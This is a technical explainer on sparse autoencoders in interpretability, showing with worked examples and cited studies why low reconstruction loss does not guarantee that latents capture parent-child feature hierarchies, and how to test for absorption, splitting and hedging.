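# Reconstruction loss and hierarchical structure in learned representations: why a low loss is not enough, and what to test beside it

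## What reconstruction loss measures, and what it means to capture a hierarchy

An autoencoder is a neural network that turns its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared difference between an input and its reconstruction. Researchers hope the code will describe the input in terms of useful concepts, many of which are kinds of other concepts. For example, a dog is a kind of animal, and a comma is a kind of punctuation mark. An autoencoder can rebuild its inputs exactly even if its code omits or distorts these relations.

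An autoencoder might have one learned unit, or latent, for "animal" and another for "dog", each adding its own direction to the reconstruction when it fires. If $a$ is the animal direction and $d$ is whatever sets dogs apart from other animals, a dog input is $x = a + d$. Both latents could fire on it, one adding $a$ and the other $d$. Or the dog latent could add $a + d$ by itself, with the animal latent firing on cats and horses but not on dogs. Both solutions reconstruct $x$ exactly, so the loss is zero in each, but the second model's animal latent would miss every dog if used as an animal detector. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this pattern feature absorption and reported it in a working language model, where a latent that fired on most words beginning with "S" did not fire on "short".

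### From autoencoders to sparse autoencoders

A classic autoencoder's code has fewer numbers than its input, so the network cannot simply copy the input and has to keep what matters most for reconstructing it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions, but only a few of them can be active on any one input.

Most SAEs today take as input activation vectors from another network. In a language model, for example, an activation vector is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one word or word fragment. Single neurons in such a layer are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons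 by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. SAEs are meant to recover those directions. The paper's SAEs were trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i .$$

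Here $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weights and offsets, and $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, one column of the decoder's weight matrix. In the simplest case, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A latent at zero is inactive. Each latent therefore has a rule for when it fires and a direction it contributes, and either can be wrong on its own. In the dog example, the animal latent has the right direction but the wrong rule.

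The standard training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss for one input. The second is the sum of all the firing strengths, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much sparsity counts. Designers would rather penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Designers therefore penalise the sum instead. A network could reduce this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $w_i$ to compensate, so designers usually fix the directions at length one. The penalty also weakens latents that ought to fire strongly, an effect that researchers call shrinkage.

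### The usual measures

A raw squared error means little by itself, because activations in one layer may be far larger than in another. Explained variance removes the scale. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of synthetic data, it is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the average squared distance of the inputs from their mean. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than answering every input with the mean. Some papers report the remainder, $1 - R^2$, as the fraction of variance unexplained or the normalised error.

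A reconstruction loss means almost nothing without L0, the average number of latents active on one input. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector. They also warn that an SAE with more latents in total (a greater width) has a looser bottleneck and so reaches a low error more easily. A similar loss between two SAEs is therefore informative only when their L0 and width are also similar.

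Squared error has a further weakness, which is that it counts an error in any direction equally, while the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. The cross-entropy score checks this. An evaluator runs the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measures its cross-entropy, the penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the word that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs, compute

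$$\text{score} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the cross-entropy of the untouched model, $H^*$ the value with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the value when zeros replace the activation altogether. A score of 1 means that the swap did no damage to prediction.

High scores are easy to get here because replacing a layer's activations with zeros wrecks a language model. If the cross-entropy is 2.0 with the original activations, 12.0 with zeros and 2.2 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.98, even though a rise of 0.2 can be a serious loss of ability. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations, scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues,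 2024) avoids the problem by reporting the increase in cross-entropy directly.

None of these formulas includes a term for a relation between two latents. Both solutions to the dog example have an explained variance of 1 and a cross-entropy score of 1. The wrong solution even scores better on L0, because it activates one latent on a dog while the tidy solution activates two.

### The main SAE designs

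Three common designs differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents fire. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, an idea that goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). It needs no sparsity penalty, so its main training objective is the reconstruction loss, and L0 is $k$.

BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the $B \times k$ strongest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, rather than $k$ for each input, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the code for one input no longer depends on the others in the batch.

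Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE has its own learned threshold. The latent outputs zero below that threshold and the unchanged value above it, which avoids shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly and train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

Matryoshka SAEs change the objective itself. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order, choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, and require the first $m$ latents to rebuild the input alone for every $m$ in the set:

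$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

plus an auxiliary term. Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. If "animal" falls in the first group and "dog" in a later one, the first group has to rebuild dogs without the dog latent, and so the animal latent is useful on dogs after all.

A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time. It starts with the whole input, selects the latent whose direction fits it best, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. After each subtraction, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just used. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed this SAE for hierarchies, on the view that parent and child features in real networks tend to be orthogonal to each other and that standard SAEs handle this badly.

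### What counts as a hierarchy

Chanin and colleagues define a feature as the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, assemble such pairs into a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows run from general features to more specific ones and never form a loop. They omit any arrow that a longer path makes redundant, so "animal" has no arrow to "golden retriever" if a path already runs through "dog". Unlike in a strict tree, a feature may have several parents, as "guide dog" would under both "dog" and "working animal".

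In a hierarchy, the child concept implies the parent but not the reverse, as being a dog implies being an animal. Correlated concepts need not have this relationship. Leashes and dogs often appear together, but neither implies the other, so a test that detects only frequent co-occurrence does not show that one concept is the parent of another.

There is less agreement on how strictly a child feature should imply its parent. Grandien and colleagues write that a child "typically" implies its parent, and their working example places "tennis racket" under "tennis", a looser relation than one being a kind of the other. For example, a blurred racket in a photograph may belong to a squash player. The rule can be exact in synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set a child feature's strength to zero whenever its parent is absent, and can also make siblings exclude each other, since no creature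 is both a dog and a bird.

The relation also seems to have a geometric form inside a language model. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) draws on earlier work by Park and colleagues in which the vector for "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what makes a dog a corgi. If that is right, any latent that fully reconstructs the corgi vector by itself already includes the dog direction, so activating the dog latent on corgis as well would not reduce the reconstruction loss.

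### Three things "captured" can mean

The weakest claim is that the general feature and the specific one each have a latent. Even this can be false. Bussmann and colleagues describe SAEs in which "punctuation mark" splits into separate latents for full stops, question marks and commas, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. The general direction is then present only as a component of each narrow one. A latent may also mix in parts of correlated features, which researchers call feature hedging.

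A stronger claim is that whenever the child's latent is active, the parent's is active too. The dog example passes the first test but fails this one. So does a case that Bussmann and colleagues traced in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired consistently on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" latent fired on it instead. A list of latents with short descriptions would show "female words" for both SAEs.

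The most demanding claim is that the model's own levels or links express the relation. An ordinary SAE is an unordered list of latents. Even if every latent exists and fires correctly, nothing in the model records that "dog" belongs under "animal", so an analyst has to work out the links between parent and child latents afterwards. Matryoshka SAEs order latents from coarse to fine but don't link them. Generative autoencoders can have several levels of latent variables, though a level may carry almost no information about the input. Muchane and colleagues build the links into the model. Each latent in their top layer has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active, so a child cannot fire without its parent.

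That guarantee covers how the latents are connected but doesn't ensure that their meanings form a hierarchy. For example, Muchane and colleagues show a "marriage" latent with "engagement", "divorce" and "marriage" beneath it. Divorce is related to marriage but isn't a kind of marriage. The looser definition, which places rackets under tennis, would probably allow this link, but a strict one would not. A model can therefore satisfy the third claim by construction even though its hierarchy is open to dispute. A plain SAE could in principle satisfy the first two claims perfectly without satisfying the third. An evaluator should decide which claim to test before choosing a test.

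### Why loss became the yardstick, and why its users need more

Researchers use reconstruction loss mostly because it is convenient. Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so there are no labels to score an SAE against, and computing the loss doesn't require any. It also takes very little compute, and training already minimises it. Plotting the error against L0 gives a simple chart that can show when a new design beats an old one.

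Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single measure of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was working and found nothing satisfactory. They tried measuring the total information in the SAE and its data, but SAEs with hundreds of active latents could score better than sparser ones. They settled on combining reconstruction loss with manual inspection, counts of how often latents fired, and toy models with known features.

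Later work often relied on the loss alone. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda judged BatchTopK by reconstruction and sparsity, and expected its latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are alike. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used human raters and automated scoring, and found that three designs rated about equally, but they acknowledged that it was unclear how well such ratings track what makes an SAE useful.

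Reconstruction loss is useful because an SAE that reconstructs its inputs badly has certainly missed something. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for accurate reconstruction at a fixed sparsity has produced interpretable latents, but they call the trade-off between error and L0 "necessary but not sufficient". Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time. It could assign each possible input its own latent and reach zero loss at an L0 of 1 without capturing any structure. By late 2026, Barez and colleagues had listed feature absorption alongside reconstruction loss among the usual evaluations and reported that gains in loss and sparsity do not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

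A latent that fails to fire where it should causes problems in practical tasks. Someone studying how a language model handles animals may collect the inputs on which the animal latent fires, find no dogs, and wrongly conclude that the model does not class dogs as animals. The stakes are higher in monitoring, where Chanin and colleagues consider latents meant to track bias or deception. The cases these latents miss may look arbitrary, and nobody knows in advance which they are. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by setting latents by hand, fails in a way that is harder to notice. Turning off the animal latent on a dog input has no effect, because that latent is already at zero and the dog latent still adds the animal direction.

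## Work out which wrong solutions the loss would accept

An evaluator can learn a lot about a training objective before training anything by writing down the code a good model should learn and some bad ones, then computing the loss of each by hand. Two features are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

In the dog example, let the directions $a$, for "animal", and $d$, for what sets dogs apart from other animals, be orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose 20% of inputs show an animal other than a dog, so $x = a$; 10% show a dog, so $x = a + d$; and the other 70% show no animal, so $x = 0$.

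### Absorption and splitting

A faithful pair of latents points along $a$ and $d$. Both fire at strength 1 on a dog, and only the animal latent fires on a cat. In an absorbed pair, the dog latent points along $a + d$, scaled to length one. It fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$ on a dog and reconstructs the input alone, so the animal latent does not fire. The pairs compare as follows, averaged over all inputs.

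| | Faithful pair | Absorbed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 0 | 0 |
| L0 (number of active latents) | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 |
| L1 (sum of firing strengths) | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 = 0.341 |
| Share of animals on which the animal latent fires (its recall) | 1 | 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 |

The reconstruction loss is the same in both columns. Any penalty on L0 or L1 therefore makes the total loss lower for the absorbed pair, whose animal latent misses a third of all animals. An ordinary encoder can produce this code, since an animal latent that computes $\text{ReLU}((a-d)\cdot x)$ outputs 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog.

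There is also a whole range of solutions between the faithful pair and the absorbed one. Pick any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, let the animal latent fire at strength $1-\delta$ on dogs, and point the dog latent along $d + \delta a$. The error is still zero. This is soft absorption, and its L1 is

$$0.2 + 0.1\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right),$$

which falls from 0.4 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.362 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.341 at $\delta = 1$. It falls the whole way, so training with an L1 penalty can slide from the faithful pair to the absorbed one without meeting any obstacle. L0 behaves differently. It stays at 0.4 until the animal latent goes completely silent on dogs, and then drops to 0.3.

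TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but their fixed limit of $k$ active latents has a similar effect. With $k = 1$, only one latent in the faithful pair can be active on a dog. That leaves an error of 1 on each dog, or 0.1 on average, while the absorbed pair still has no error. With a larger $k$, absorption frees a slot that the SAE can use for an unrelated feature, which also lowers the loss.

None of this depends on the particular probabilities. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that every local optimum of the L1-penalised objective must satisfy, assuming an ideal encoder. For two latents $i$ and $j$ at an angle $\theta_{ij}$ it reads

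$$-\cos\theta_{ij} \;\in\; \text{convex hull}\left\{ \frac{\bar z_j}{|\min \bar z_j|} \;:\; z_i = 0 \right\},$$

where $z_i$ is the firing strength of latent $i$ and $\bar z_j$ is that of latent $j$ minus its mean. The convex hull of a set of numbers is simply the interval from the smallest to the largest. The condition therefore concerns how widely latent $j$ varies on the inputs where latent $i$ is off.

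In the faithful pair, the dog latent is always off when the animal latent is off, so the interval shrinks to the single point −1. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, meaning that both latents point the same way. Their cosine is 0, so the faithful pair is not an optimum. In the absorbed pair, the dog latent still fires on some inputs where the animal latent is off, so the interval runs from −1 to 9. The cosine is 0.71, and the condition holds because −0.71 lies inside that interval.

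So an optimal SAE of this kind contains no latent that fires only when another one does. A plain SAE could represent a parent and child faithfully, but L1 training does not favor keeping them. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on web text from a middle layer of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 active latents (about 14 million pairs). Violations appeared when the same SAE ran on French, German or code, and they tended to be nested pairs. For example, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for "as/like" fired. An evaluator who tests an SAE on text unlike its training data may therefore find hierarchies caused only by the mismatch.

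The same arithmetic produces feature splitting when every animal belongs to a kind with its own feature. Suppose the 20% are all cats, with their own orthogonal direction $c$. A faithful dictionary has three latents (animal, cat and dog) and uses two of them on every animal, so L0 and L1 are both 0.6. A split dictionary has two latents, along $a + c$ and $a + d$. Its error is also zero, but its L0 is 0.3 and its L1 is 0.42. It is sparser and smaller than the faithful dictionary, but it has no latent for animals in general.

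Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The animal latent of the absorbed pair stands for "animal, but not a dog". Both splitting and absorption produce latents that never fire together. Extra width makes splitting finer, with no natural stopping point. If two latents fire on one data point, a single latent pointing at that point can rebuild it with less total firing strength. The extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, with one latent per input, is therefore an optimal solution for a wide enough dictionary.

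### Hedging

Now suppose the autoencoder has a single latent. It cannot represent both features, so the best one could hope for is a latent that represents the animal feature and ignores what is special about dogs. Such a latent reconstructs cats exactly and leaves an error of 1 on every dog, so the average loss is 0.1.

Tilt that latent towards $d$ by an angle $\theta$, and let it fire on each input at whatever strength gives the best reconstruction. The error is $\sin^2\theta$ on other animals and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on dogs, so the average loss is

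$$E(\theta) = 0.2\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The loss is lowest at 22.5 degrees, where it is 0.059. The tilted latent is slightly wrong about every cat, but its error on dogs is much smaller than the clean latent's, and its loss is 41% lower. L0 is 0.3 in both cases, since the clean latent already fired on dogs. In the absorption example, the reconstruction loss was the same for a right and a wrong answer, but here it is lower for the wrong one.

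Starting from the right answer, $\theta = 0$, does not help either, because the slope of $E$ there is negative and training immediately moves away from the clean direction. More generally, if other animals have probability $q$ and dogs have probability $r$, the best tilt satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2r/q$, so the tilt is zero only if there are no dogs.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named the problem in *Feature Hedging* and trained single-latent SAEs on this kind of data. In one experiment, the parent occurred on a quarter of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The trained latent's overlap with the child direction was about a quarter of its overlap with the parent direction. The formula above gives a ratio of 0.24.

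Hedging comes from the reconstruction loss and gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as an SAE gets wider. Changing the width to reduce one therefore tends to worsen the other. An evaluator can tell them apart by checking the weights, because hedging shifts a latent's encoder and decoder together, whereas absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

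Any correlation between features can cause hedging, not just a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, a latent for one picks up some of the other. A strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this, because the mixed latent would also fire on inputs that contain only the other feature. A strict hierarchy has no such inputs, and Chanin and colleagues found that raising the penalty did not help there. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other.

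To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. If a new latent takes over a feature that older latents had partly carried, those older latents should lose that component. On Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, the old latents moved more than chance would predict in every SAE they tested, from 128 latents to 65,536, and they moved by far the most in the narrow ones. In a separate trial with one added latent, the new latent learned to fire on stylesheet scripts in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. That old latent seems to have represented a parent feature and carried part of its child. Even very wide SAEs appear to miss some of a language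 model's features, so hedging is probably the norm.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if too few latents are allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built data from 50 correlated features in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), with 11 active on an average input. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features, but when the L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

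They then built a dictionary from the true features and ran it at the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained dictionary, which wrongly mixed features, had an error of 2.73, or 44% lower. On the usual chart of error against L0, the true dictionary does worse than the trained one wherever L0 is below 11. A researcher who found the correct dictionary for a language model and judged it by such a chart could well reject it.

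The paper also proves, for two features and one active latent, that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. In a small experiment, training moved an SAE away from the correct solution it started from. The data had five features, two active on average, and one feature was correlated with the other four. The SAE could use only an average of 1.8 latents per input, and the latents for those four features each took on a component of the fifth.

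The damage is hard to undo later in training. SAEs that started with an L0 of 2 and were raised to the correct value of 11 kept many wrong latents, while those that started at 20 and were lowered to 11 recovered the right features. Someone unsure of the correct L0 should therefore start too high and lower it during training.

For real models, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share mixed-in components point in more similar directions, and on the synthetic data this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, also roughly where the SAEs' latents best classified labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly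 too low than at finding the best one. It also does not distinguish hedging from absorption, since the absorbed pair in the dog example has a cosine of 0.71 without any hedging.

### What a nested loss repairs and what it costs

We can now train the dog example with the Matryoshka loss. The first group, which has to rebuild the input alone, holds only the animal latent, and the second group holds both.

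The faithful animal latent leaves out $d$ on each dog, for an average error of 0.1. The absorbed animal latent does not fire on dogs, so it leaves out all of $a + d$, whose squared length is 2, for an average error of 0.2. Both complete pairs reconstruct everything, so they tie on full reconstruction, but the total nested loss is correctly lower for the faithful pair (0.1) than for the absorbed pair (0.2).

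But the first group is also an SAE with one latent, and hedging lowers the loss of such an SAE. By itself it would tilt by the full 22.5 degrees. The second group pulls it part of the way back, because a tilted animal latent leaves a small error on cats that the dog latent, which can only add and never subtract, fails to cancel. If the dog latent sits at a right angle to the tilted animal latent, the total is

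$$0.3 - 0.2\cos 2\theta - 0.1\sin 2\theta ,$$

which is lowest at 13.3 degrees, where it is 0.076. The faithful pair's total is 0.1. The nested loss has removed the reason for absorption, but its value is still lower for a hedged solution than for the faithful one.

Chanin and colleagues propose giving each group's loss its own weight. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, so at some intermediate weight the two should roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost clean latents. They also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b with five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, weighting each group's loss at 0.75 times that of the next larger group. These did better on several benchmarks than SAEs with equal weights or no nesting. But one weight cannot always suit every parent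 and its children. In the example above, the best tilt depends on how common the child is.

A nested loss doesn't always put the general latent first, either. In the earlier data, where every animal is a cat or a dog, there may be room for only one latent. A clean animal latent then leaves an error of 0.3, while a latent for cats alone, along $a + c$, leaves 0.2. If ten equally common kinds of animal made up the same 30% of inputs, the animal latent would still leave 0.3, but a latent for a single kind would leave 0.54. Parents with only two or three children are therefore most likely to be missing from the small groups, and an evaluator should include some in any test.

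Other loss terms can favor one of several tied solutions without ordering the latents. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty based on decoder directions and on how latents fire across a batch, which pushes the SAE to select the same latents consistently. The paper reports less splitting and absorption with no drop in reconstruction quality.

### Composed features and other ties

Sparsity also rewards invented features. Suppose 20% of inputs are red but not triangles, 20% are triangles but not red, and 10% are red triangles, with orthogonal directions for "red" and "triangle". Two latents can reconstruct every input perfectly, with an L0 of 0.6. A spare latent can instead represent red triangles on its own, using the sum of the two directions. This lowers L0 to 0.5 and L1 from 0.6 to 0.54, while the error stays at zero, but the "red" latent now fails to activate on a third of red inputs. Chanin and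 colleagues credit this observation to earlier work by Till.

Nobody could tell this from absorption by looking only at when the "red" latent fires, yet there was no hierarchy in the data. A composed latent can also mislead a test of structure in the other direction. A red triangle is always red, so a test for one-way implication may classify "red triangle" as a child of "red" even though the model under study has only two independent features. Composition requires a wide SAE. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 faithful latents but 100 composed ones, so suspicion should grow with the size of the SAE.

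Even for a single feature, different solutions can have the same loss. In the middle layers of many language models, a few huge activation values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction $g$ exactly in infinitely many ways. One latent along $g$ works, and so do two latents along $g + e$ and $g - e$, because the $e$ parts cancel. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and took the 50 latents whose removal degraded the model most. Only 6.4% of these had a counterpart in another run.

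Adding an L1 penalty raised that figure to 94.9%. L0 and the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction barely changed, going from 64.00 to 63.47 and from 0.1394 to 0.1387 respectively. The penalty helps because one latent pointing straight at $g$ needs less total firing strength than two slanted ones. For the same reason, L1 is lower for the absorbed pair, where one latent pointing straight at $a + d$ replaces two. An L1 penalty can therefore help or harm structure, and we have to calculate which it does in each case.

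The same dominant direction can make explained variance nearly useless as a measure. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. An SAE could therefore miss a whole hierarchy outside the dominant direction with hardly any effect on the total variance explained.

### What theory says about the boundaries

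The dog example has one child at a time. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study families in which several children are present at once and work out when a sparse code will drop the children and keep only the parent. They also call this absorption, but it is almost the reverse of a silent parent, because the parent latent fires on everything and the code loses the differences between the children.

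Their data have a parent direction $v$ and children $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are orthogonal directions of length one and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive each child is. With $k$ children present, the input is $kv + \alpha \sum r_i$. Let each active latent cost $\lambda$. One latent per child leaves no error and costs $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the children's details, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone is the cheaper code when

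$$\lambda \;\geq\; \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four. More distinctive children survive a higher penalty, and children that appear in larger groups disappear at a lower penalty. With one child, both codes use one latent, so there is no boundary and the formula does not apply to the kind of absorption in the dog example.

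Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic data in 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. The observed switching point was within about 5% of the prediction in all 30. This is limited support, because the check compares the same two codes from which the formula was derived. It mainly shows that the formula still works when the number of children present varies at random. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and 12 of 16 switched within one step of the predicted budget. The other four all involved families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside some of the children's details.

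The evidence from a real language model is mixed. The team preregistered a test on Pythia-160m, a small open model, using 50 families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the boundary and how often one latent dominated a family. The result was +0.41, much of which was an artifact of family size. They then designed another measure based on decoder directions, fixed it in advance, and tested it on new families, finding correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. This gives the formula some support, but it rests on one small model and a measure chosen after the first had failed. For now, the formula is more useful for understanding the direction of each quantity's effect than for predicting what a particular SAE will do.

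It also hypothesizes that nested losses have another drawback. Once the first group holds a parent latent, firing an extra latent for a child's details lowers the loss only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. With two children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, this halves the boundary on $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.25, so a nested SAE might lose fine distinctions at a smaller $\lambda$.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) shows more broadly that recovering a feature's direction does not in general guarantee recovering its firing pattern, or vice versa. The absorbed pair shows both failures. Its animal latent has the right direction but the wrong firing pattern, while its dog latent fires on exactly the right inputs but has the wrong direction. The two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, for instance when a single feature dominates each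 event. The paper derives merging, splitting and absorption from the objective itself, before considering any limits of the data, encoder or training, so collecting more data would not remove them.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, proves that the correct features are the global minimum of the loss and that absorption occurs at spurious local minima, which better optimisation or a few restarts might escape. But the proof holds only under certain conditions, including one on how sparse the features are, and a child feature that always occurs with its parent probably violates them. In the dog example, at least, the absorbed pair has the same reconstruction loss as the faithful pair and lower L0 and L1, so restarting training would not help, and the objective would have to change.

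Training may not reach the predicted optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof that the best dictionary for two nested features has one latent along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child, which is the absorbed pair. The paper's experiment packed 256 features into 64 dimensions and varied the share in nested pairs from none to all. In 3,500 training runs, no L1-penalised SAE recovered all the features or learned a latent that merged two of them.

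Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. In the 200 runs that followed the original protocol, the typical true feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, below the 0.95 required for recovery, and the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting made no difference. The conditions were hard, with four features per dimension and about eight active at once, and the amount of nesting had little effect, so the experiment is weak evidence about hierarchy itself. But it does show a wrong solution that the two-feature arithmetic doesn't predict, because a dense code can reconstruct the data well even when its latents match the true features poorly.

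### Questions to ask of any objective

- For one parent and one child, which of the faithful, absorbed, split and hedged codes have the same reconstruction loss? Which other term separates them, and in which direction?
- Are there enough latents, and a high enough L0, to represent the parent and child together? If not, is the loss lower for a mixture than for a clean latent?
- Does any term require the general latents to rebuild the input without the specific ones? How small is the smallest group, and how heavily does its loss count?
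- Could the model lower its L0 by giving a common combination of unrelated features its own latent?
- Does one direction hold most of the variance, and what is the loss without it?
- Is the wrong solution the optimum, or only a place where training gets stuck?

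## Test the method on synthetic data whose hierarchy is known

Working out codes by hand shows which wrong solutions can satisfy an objective, but not which solution training will reach. To test that, an evaluator can build data from chosen features, train the method on them, and compare the learned latents with the features. This comparison is not possible with a language model, because its true features are unknown. Synthetic data are also easier for an SAE than a real model's activations, because every feature is a single direction. A method that fails on synthetic data is therefore unlikely to do better on a language model, though one that succeeds may still fail there.

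### Building the data

A good model to copy is SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard dataset in the benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each input is the sum of the features present in it:

$$x = b + \sum_i c_i\,u_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (a vector of length one), $c_i$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a fixed offset. An absent feature has a strength of zero.

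The directions start random, and a short optimisation reduces their overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable with 21 features per dimension, and the absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and every parent has four children, so a tree holds 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. Together the trees hold 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

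To make one input, the program randomly chooses which features are present, using a set frequency for each feature and weak random correlations between features. It removes any child feature whose parent is absent. If several siblings remain under one parent, it keeps one at random. It then multiplies each child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average, so a weak "animal" feature comes with a weak "dog" feature. About 34 features are active on an average input.

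Removing children also makes them rarer than intended. Suppose animals appear in 30% of inputs and dogs should appear in 10%. If the program drew dogs 10% of the time and then deleted those without an animal, dogs would appear in only 3% of inputs. The program therefore draws dogs with probability 0.1/0.3, or one third. A similar correction makes up for children removed because of their siblings. Without these corrections, the deepest features would be so rare that an SAE might miss them for that reason alone.

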